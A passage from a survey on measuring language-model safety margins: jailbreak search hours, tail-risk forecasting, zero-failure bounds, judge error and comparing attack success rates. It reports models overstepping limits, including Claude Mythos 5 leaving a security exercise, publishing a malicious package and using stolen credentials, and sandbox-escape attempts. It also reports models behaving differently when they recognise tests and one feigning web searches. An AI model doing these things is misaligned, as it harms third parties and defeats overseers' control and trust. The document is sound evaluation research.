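The average of the three successful searches is four hours, but this leaves out the two hardest cases. Counting the unfinished searches as ten hours each raises the average to 6.4 hours, which is still too low because both would have taken longer than ten hours. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the best estimate is the total time divided by the number of successes, or 32 ÷ 3 ≈ 10.7 hours. The median is six hours however long the two unfinished searches would have taken, so it is a safer summary when more than half of the searches succeed.

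When no search succeeds, the data give only a lower bound on the average time needed. If the chance of success per hour is constant, a search of T hours that finds nothing shows with 95% confidence that this average is more than about T/3. For example, 30 hours without success would rule out an average below about ten hours. OpenAI doesn't state how many hours the four organizations spent on Astra, so their result is good news but provides no lower bound in hours.

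Even a known total can mislead. Suppose a developer offers a bounty, and 100 people spend three hours each trying to claim it, for a total of 300 hours. If the only working attack takes one person seven hours to develop, none of them will find it, although a single expert who kept working for seven hours would. A report should therefore give the number of people and the length of each person's search along with the total. The reason for stopping also matters, because testers who give up whenever a system looks hard will cut their searches short on the systems that would have taken longest, and the estimate will be too low.

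A failed search is also evidence only about the kinds of attack the searchers tried. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the Institute's experts broke the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 within hours. These results are compatible because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, whereas the Institute's experts could learn from each failure. OpenAI also fixed the reported jailbreaks before launch, so the two groups may have tested different versions.

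### Hours that nobody works

Automation makes expert hours harder to interpret. If an expert spends one hour setting up a search and a program then runs it for eleven, the search has taken one hour of expert time but twelve hours from start to finish. A developer worried about scarce experts would want to know the expert time, while one who hopes to detect the attack in progress would want the total time.

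Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The Institute's experts still found universal jailbreaks within hours. A long automated search therefore does not guarantee that a skilled person will find nothing, and machine hours cannot be converted into expert hours at a fixed rate.

The relationship between expert hours and the strength of a model's defenses is also changing. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A team that has such a tool may need far fewer expert hours for its next search, even if the defenses are as strong as before. For Astra, OpenAI reports 200,000 processor-hours for one part of its automated search. That figure leaves out the computation used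 by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer automated attackers achieve more with the same amount, so it doesn't follow that Astra got less than a third of the testing.

For a time to remain meaningful, testers would have to report the expert's working hours, the computation used, and the tools the expert already had. Otherwise, a fall from seven hours to one could mean either that the defenses got worse or that the attackers got better software.

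### The margin of a system

Expert hours usually measure the security of a deployed system, in which the model is one of several obstacles, while most of the earlier measures concern the model's own tendency to refuse. The Institute credits the progress partly to finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster and partly to monitoring such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that check conversations in real time.

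In OpenAI's layered safeguards for GPT-5.6, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reads the conversation and blocks high-risk replies. On deliberately difficult examples, the full system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. The lower rate for cyber is consistent with the Institute's success in finding cyber jailbreaks, although the examples in the two fields may not be equally difficult.

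OpenAI also tested the best jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after further fixes. The drop from 83.0% to 10.0% comes from the blocking rather than the model. The final zero applies to an attack OpenAI already knew about, so it doesn't show how long the next one would take to find.

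A system can therefore be fairly hard to jailbreak even if its model is weak. OpenAI reports that on a fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of attacks, while Astra resisted 97.3%. These tests probably cover the models without their monitors, since OpenAI reports the monitors' performance separately. Yet Timm and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a commercial product, found no universal jailbreak for biology. A measure based on the model's logits or hidden states might have correctly rated the model as very fragile, but that rating would not have applied to the product, at least for the attacks Timm and colleagues tried.

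We can learn little from a system's hours about what would happen if somebody stole the weights or found a route around the monitors. The figure can also go out of date, because the developer can change the system at any time. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, so the six hours may not apply to the current system. The Institute could not verify how well the final version worked. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak that the Institute reported, and the Institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones. The time from each fix to the next jailbreak would be more useful to a developer than the time to the first.

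The hour count leaves out some obstacles that real attackers face. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly ask for dangerous help, so an attacker who needs seven hours of trial and error might lose several accounts, while a tester with permission can presumably carry on. In this respect, a real attack could be slower and more expensive than the test suggests.

Other features of the system could shorten the time an attacker needs. OpenAI gives verified security professionals more freedom through a setting called Daybreak Blue. With it, Astra completed 92% of requests for a working demonstration of a software flaw, compared with 2.4% without it. OpenAI lists stolen accounts among the threats it plans for. Daybreak Blue keeps safeguards against work outside its intended scope, but an attacker who took over an account with this setting would rarely need a jailbreak to get such a demonstration.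 For these requests, the system's margin can therefore be several hours for one user and almost none for another.

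## Whether measured margins predict failures in use

Developers usually measure a safety margin on a few hundred or a few thousand requests, then release the model to people who may send it billions. A failure too rare to appear in the test can happen every day in use. Users may also ask for different things than the testers did, and attackers may change their methods once they have seen the defense. Researchers have made the most progress on the difference in scale.

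### Forecasting the riskiest request

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a request's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behavior, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They extrapolate to requests nobody has sent yet, whereas SABER extrapolates to more attempts at the same requests.

Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. The more requests people send, the higher the highest one is likely to be. The method forecasts this increase as follows:

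1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of test requests that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 requests, this is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the scores and the logarithms of these shares.
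5. Extend the line to smaller shares, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

In an invented example, the tenth-highest elicitation probability among 1,000 requests is 0.01%, the highest is 0.1%, and the scores in between fall on a line. The score rises by about 0.29 each time the share of requests with at least that score becomes ten times smaller.

| Share of requests | Score | Elicitation probability |
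|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.65 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.07 | 5.4% |

The riskiest of a million requests would therefore get a harmful reply about once in 18 tries, although no request in the test got one more often than once in 1,000 tries. The double logarithm keeps the forecasts below 100%. A straight line through log p would multiply the probability by ten with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, reaching 100% for the riskiest of a million and an impossible 1,000% for the riskiest of ten million.

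The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many values follows one of three types of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores behave this way, based on a loose analogy with the regular improvement of language models during training. The main evidence for the method is therefore how well it forecasts.

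### How close the forecasts came

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. They divided the requests into small evaluation sets and much larger "deployment" sets, and used results from the small sets to forecast results on the large ones. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions.

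In forecasts of the risk among 90,000 requests from only 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of set sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single riskiest request were that close, and 34% were too low. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they give developers false reassurance.

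The table shows the typical factor by which each method was wrong, calculated from the average errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | 47 | 235 |
| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure if each request gets one reply | 19 | 330 |

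The typical error was 47-fold, though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. Increasing the number of test requests from 100 to 1,000 reduced the typical error for the riskiest request from about 105-fold to 22-fold.

In most of these tests, a failure meant producing one particular sentence. A single forward pass gives the probability of that sentence, but a model could convey the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the riskiest request in the test would remain the riskiest. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in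 the larger set, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. The larger sets had at most 10,000 requests, so these forecasts did not extend as far as those in the other tests.

The method also worked when no one was attacking the model. Jones and colleagues wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave a model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. For single questions, the method's forecasts for the riskiest system prompt were typically off by a factor of about 1.1, compared with 1.3 for the bell curve. For averages over several questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's answer to such a question may differ from what it does when it can take the action.

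In all of these tests, "deployment" only means a larger sample of requests produced by the same procedure as the smaller one. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies, and the larger samples were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones, far short of the billions of requests a popular model receives. The 86% therefore measures how well a small sample predicts a larger one of the same kind, not how well a test predicts real use. In real use, the setting can matter as much as the request. Changing only the system prompt raised one attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%.

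### Measuring very small probabilities

These forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring small probabilities takes many replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plain harmful requests to five open models. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The judge may have wrongly labeled some of these replies as harmful.

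To avoid sampling so many replies, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its hidden states away from refusal, sample replies from the copy, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the copy gives harmful replies half the time, and each of those replies is 5,000 times less likely from the original. The original's elicitation probability is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01%. Direct sampling would produce one harmful reply in 10,000 on average, while a few hundred replies from the copy can be enough to estimate the probability. In their tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

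Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary, non-adversarial rewording could change a request's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording therefore poorly predicts how the model will respond when other users word the same request differently. Like Jones and colleagues, they use extreme-value theory to forecast the risk of unseen requests, and they report accurate forecasts of both average and worst-case risk.

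*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare behavior from the model's replies alone. The method generates prompts at random by a fixed mathematical rule and moves toward the behavior in stages. Each stage keeps the prompts with the most extreme replies and generates similar ones. If three stages each keep a tenth of the prompts, and 30% of the final group produce the behavior, its estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%.

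Eshra and colleagues applied this to excessively long and repetitive replies, not to harmful compliance. Their estimates varied substantially with the rule that generated the prompts. They therefore describe their probabilities as reference measures for comparing models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behavior will occur in use.

### What zero failures prove

Many safety tests record only whether each reply failed, and a good model may have no failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses an old statistical rule to work out what zero failures establish.

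If replies fail independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in 1,000 tests is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. A thousand tests without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 0.3%. The true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%, and at 0.3% a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

When the number of tests n is large, the limit is about 3/n. It is 0.57% after 520 tests with no failures (AdvBench has 520 prompts) and 0.14% after 2,100. The next table shows how often a model with a known failure rate would pass every test.

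| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Kaur argues against dismissing such tests altogether, because they are informative about common failures. Passing all 520 tests is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is almost useless for distinguishing between rates that low.

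The calculation assumes independent tests, but benchmark prompts often come in families built from the same template. Suppose 1,000 prompts fall into families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. This leaves the equivalent of about 526 independent tests, so the limit rises from 0.3% to roughly 0.57%. When an expert attacks the model with 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

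A failure rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or replies. Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts had led Claude 2, an early model, to give a reply worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five replies per prompt, but the published results don't include the number of bad replies. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience.

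### What more tests can't fix

Running more tests of the same kind reduces only statistical uncertainty. As Kaur points out, a perfect result on one mix of requests puts no limit on the failure rate for a different mix. A model could fail only on a type of request that is common in use but almost absent from the test, and more prompts from the same source would be unlikely to reveal the failures, however many were added.

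Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with about 9,000 requests from real users. On one measure, the average similarity was 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real requests. The real requests came from ordinary conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that would make it possible to test this.

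Data from use can narrow this gap. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts with real requests after release, so that the sample reflects current use. But recent traffic can't represent attacks that nobody has invented yet. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues are the strongest evidence against trusting a low failure rate. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses tested, though most of the 12 had reported failure rates near zero.

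A failed attack is more informative if the testers know how good the attack is. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a model known to have the weakness. If the attack rarely succeeds against that model, its failure against another is weak evidence of safety. If it also succeeds against models with an acceptable level of safety, its success rate doesn't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

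### Test scores and real traffic

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behavior. Direct comparisons of test results with behavior in use are rare because only developers can see most of the traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compares test scores for several GPT-5 models with the rates of rule-breaking in ChatGPT after release.

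The tests use what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, requests from real traffic that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at nine categories of prohibited content over three successive model updates, which gives 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the rate of prohibited content in real traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The test scores predicted the direction of the change in only seven of the 13, about what chance would give.

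These are some of the comparisons:

| Content and models | Replies that failed the test | Violations per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% → 2.1% | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0% → 0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

Three of the six wrong predictions concerned extremism. The test found no failures in any of the four models, so the models tied, and Williams and colleagues count a tie as a wrong prediction. Without these three cases, the tests were right seven times out of ten, which is better but based on very few comparisons.

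Test failure rates are also a poor guide to how often violations occur in use. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the tests on violence and 6.7% of those on sexual content. But in real traffic, violations involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence (110.2 vs. 13.7 per 100,000 replies), probably in part because more people ask for sexual content. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes weighting each failure rate by how often that kind of request occurs in real use.

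Williams and colleagues instead replay real conversations. They take a conversation with the previous model, remove everything after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then measure how often these replies break the rules. This predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases.

Predicting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays were on average no more accurate than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's, although they were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed most. The worst forecast was for how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this miss mainly to differences between the replay software and the real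 product. They also note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million.

Replays may do better than ordinary tests partly because they look real, and a model that can recognize a test may behave differently in it. When asked to tell tests from real use, a model identified 99–100% of transcripts from several ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of the replays, the same rate as for real conversations.

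This study compares rates of rule-breaking, not safety margins, and it leaves out business customers and software developers. No published study appears to have checked whether margins measured before release (refusal–affirmation gaps, distances in hidden states, query budgets or expert hours) predict the rate of misuse afterward. A developer with misuse records for several past models could check this by measuring those models' margins and comparing them with the records.

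### An espionage campaign

Without such a study, individual events are the next best evidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that was using Anthropic's models when the company's staff detected and stopped it. Anthropic calls its safeguards generally effective but says malicious actors continually look for ways around them.

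The margin on a single harmful request would have given little warning. Espionage takes many steps, and some of them, such as scanning a network or writing a script, can also be legitimate security work. If attackers ask for such steps one at a time, a model may help with each without any jailbreak. A model with a wide margin on an openly malicious request could therefore still be useful to spies.

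The expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak are more relevant, because such a jailbreak would keep working through all the steps. The UK AI Security Institute has found one in every system it tested, so a skilled and patient group could probably find one too. But monitoring actual use revealed this campaign, and a figure of several hours would have shown only that such a campaign was feasible, not who would attempt one or when.

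### Failures without an attacker

In 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during security tests without anyone trying to jailbreak them. Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

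Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions without the configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the model did so during a test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Most measures of a safety margin estimate what it would take to make a model comply with a request it refuses. In these incidents, the testers wanted the model to comply with their request for a break-in, and the failure was that it went outside the exercise. Even accurate measurements of the smallest successful edit, the refusal–affirmation gap, the distance to the refusal boundary and the effort needed for a jailbreak would therefore not have predicted the failure.

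Counting failures in past tests would probably have missed the problem too. Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The incidents took place in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96% chance of including none of the six.

Yet the failure was common under certain conditions. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The failure rate in use is the frequency of such conditions multiplied by the failure rate under them. If the conditions arose in one task out of 10,000, Mythos 5 would fail in 82 tasks per million. A test of 1,000 random tasks would most likely include no such conditions, but a few runs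 of an exercise that creates them would reveal the problem.

Anthropic had never run that exercise. It says its pre-release checks did not indicate misalignment this severe, and that designing tests that represent real use remains an unsolved problem. It also urges caution about the new percentages because an automated tester tries to provoke bad behavior in these simulations, nobody knows how often similar conditions occur in practice, and a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct.

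Results from one scenario also don't carry over well to another. Anthropic built a second set of tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to work in.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
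| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 looks much safer than Mythos 5 in the first scenario and somewhat less safe in the second. In a third scenario, based on an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, none of the released models carried out the attack, so testing only that scenario would have given Mythos 5 a perfect score.

Elicitation probability, applied to actions instead of replies, comes closest to being useful here. Anthropic in effect measured it after the fact, by rerunning a model many times from a point in an incident. In one incident, an internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The good outcome had been mostly luck, and a single test that recorded it would have made the model look much safer than it was. However, this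 measurement can warn of a failure before release only if the testers have thought of the right situation.

Alignment tests gave a faint warning before the release of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one with some early exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on the tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behavior.

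## When attack success rates can be compared between models

Logit gaps depend on a model's tokenizer, distances between hidden states on its internal scale, and FLOPs on its size. Attack success rates are all percentages, so they share a unit, but the model with the lower rate may not be the safer one if the rates come from different procedures or from a judge that makes different mistakes on different models.

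Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for a sound comparison. They treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability that an attack achieves its goal. To define that probability, a tester has to decide what counts as success, which requests matter and what the attacker is allowed to do. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures its probability.

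A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled. Running the same test on both models isn't enough to meet the second condition. If a developer has trained the new model on the test requests, for example, the test no longer measures the same thing in both models. Identical procedures aren't necessary either. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but can use one definition of toxicity for both.

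### The best of 392 replies against a single reply

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an older gradient-based attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures measure different things. The new attack changed only the sampling settings, drawing eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply for the judge to assess. The older attack searched for 500 steps and then drew one reply.

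If a request has a 1% chance of success per reply, at least one of 392 replies succeeds about 98% of the time. The new attack may still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest it would be fairer to give the older attack 392 tries as well, using the texts it had produced along the way.

They also tested whether the sampling settings themselves made the models more vulnerable. For each of 100 harmful requests, they drew 49 replies from each of two sizes of Llama 2 at each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature.

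These results are compatible because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more requests. Here is an invented example with ten requests:

| | Chance per reply, two requests | Chance per reply, other eight | Success rate, one reply | Success rate, best of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| High temperature | 60% | 10% | 20% | 99.5% |

Two models tested at different temperatures could have the same attack success rate when one reply is sampled and very different rates when 49 are sampled, even if they would behave identically at the same temperature.

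Attacks that get many tries per request should also be compared with plain requests that get equally many. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 attacks, with about 50 tries per request, to a baseline of one reply to each plain request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline's success rate was 31%. The best attack reached 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and at least one reply succeeded for 83% of them.

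The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so we can't tell from them which method is better. The 83% may also be inflated, because 50 replies per request give a judge 50 chances to mistake a failed attack for a success. Still, much of the apparent advantage of an elaborate attack could come simply from having 50 tries.

### Three success rates from one experiment

Even with equal numbers of tries, researchers can get different success rates by combining the results differently. Suppose an attacker has three attack texts and four requests. The first text works on requests 1 and 2, the second on request 3 and the third on request 4. The average success rate per text is 33%, the best single text works on 50% of requests, and at least one text works on 100% of them.

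A paper could report any of these three figures as its attack success rate. The label "Top-1" doesn't make clear which one is meant, because Chu and colleagues use it when each request may have its own attack text, while another paper uses it for the best single text. The figures also depend on whether the attacker developed the texts on the test requests or on different ones. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation. Readers usually can't recompute a comparable figure unless the researchers kept detailed records of individual attempts.

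Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem. If a model fails more often on requests about adult content than on requests about hate, the adult-content requests may just have been more likely to get an answer. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. The comparison makes sense if both sets of requests are samples of what real users ask, because the two rates then describe how often the model complies with each kind of request in actual use.

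### Harmful requests that aren't harmful

A success rate is also misleading if complying with the test requests does no harm. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, with ten in each of 16 categories. In some categories, models complied with 80–94% of the plain requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were innocuous. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how the subscription model of adult websites works.

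They then checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would have clearly violated the policy for one request, been borderline for seven and been clearly acceptable for two. Many of the requests only ask whether the model can do something, so a model can answer "yes" without doing it. Llama 3 refused the one request that was clearly harmful.

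Such requests can reverse a comparison between models. A model that answers harmless questions and refuses dangerous ones would score worse than one that refuses everything that sounds sensitive. The 83% above comes from the same requests, which is another reason not to read it as a rate of real harm.

### Equally accurate, but not equally fair

The judge can distort a comparison even if the requests and the number of tries are the same. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed. The judge correctly flags some share of the successes, called the true-positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags some share of the failures, called the false-positive rate (FPR). The successes make up a share α of all attacks and contribute TPR × α to the measured rate. The failures make up the remaining 1 − α and contribute FPR × (1 − α). On average, then,

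expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks on each of two models really succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. It nevertheless measures 46% for one model and 60% for the other. With 100 attacks on each model, the numbers work out as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes flagged | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
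| Failures flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The judge misses a larger share of the successful attacks on Model A and wrongly counts more failed attacks on Model B as successes. Readers could not detect this from the judge's overall accuracy, even if it were reported separately for each model.

Solving the formula for α gives a correction:

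α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The corrected success rate is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) for Model A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) for Model B, which both equal 50%. To use the correction, testers need people to label a sample of replies from each model under each attack, including replies the judge did not flag. The correction works poorly if the judge flags failures almost as often as successes, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in the rates change the result a lot.

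In practice, judges' error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models. Andriushchenko and colleagues also noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe replies for a harmful one, which was rare with other models.

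### Judges against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people on a larger scale. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using four attacks and repeated plain requests. One judge model screened the replies, and people then rated 6,642 of those it flagged, from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

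People considered only 1,437 of these replies harmful, or 22%, so nearly four out of five "successes" in this sample were false alarms. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but it also notes that the number of replies falls as the ratings rise, which supports the 22% figure.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Average accuracy was only slightly better than that, and it depended on the model under attack. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right as little as 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

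The comparison to a coin flip applies only to replies that another judge had already flagged. This sample leaves out the many plain refusals, which most judges would probably recognize, so accuracy over all replies should be much higher. But an attack success rate counts the flagged replies, so false alarms among them can inflate it substantially.

Combining several judges does not solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On replies that all the other judges got wrong, three of the judges were right only 17–30% of the time.

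The researchers correct a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. With the whole sample's precision of 22%, a reported success rate of 90% would fall to about 20%. The size of the drop varies by attack, so the correction can change how attacks rank. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it, because each of its many attempts gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless reply.

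This correction is cruder than the formula for α. It ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, because nobody labeled the replies the judge didn't flag. It also assumes that each request counted as broken has only one flagged reply. A request with several is more likely to have at least one that is really harmful.

The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If the judge's precision is 22% and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one flagged reply is harmful is 22% with one reply, 71% with five and 92% with ten. But the mistakes are probably not independent. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so collecting more flagged replies to those requests would mostly repeat the same mistake. Having people check the flagged replies would be more reliable.

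The researchers also offer a set of 41 requests on which the judges did best. Average accuracy on these is 70%, which is better but still not good. Leaving out requests that are hard to judge also changes what the test measures. Two models could do equally well on the 41 requests and very differently on subtle propaganda, which the researchers say may be hard to detect.

### The same requests, with and without an attack

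MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared benchmarks, has tried to standardize the whole procedure. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. Testers send a model 1,200 requests from 12 categories of harm, first unchanged and then rewritten with each attack from a fixed collection. The same judge labels all the replies. The main result is

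resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

Across 39 open-weight models, whose names MLCommons withheld, the average share of safe replies fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack. The share fell for every model.

Models also receive grades based on how their rate of unsafe replies compares with a reference model's. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade under attack, with 29 dropping one level and six dropping two. The "Fair" grade covers unsafe rates from 23.1% to 46.3%, so one "Fair" model can fail almost twice as often as another.

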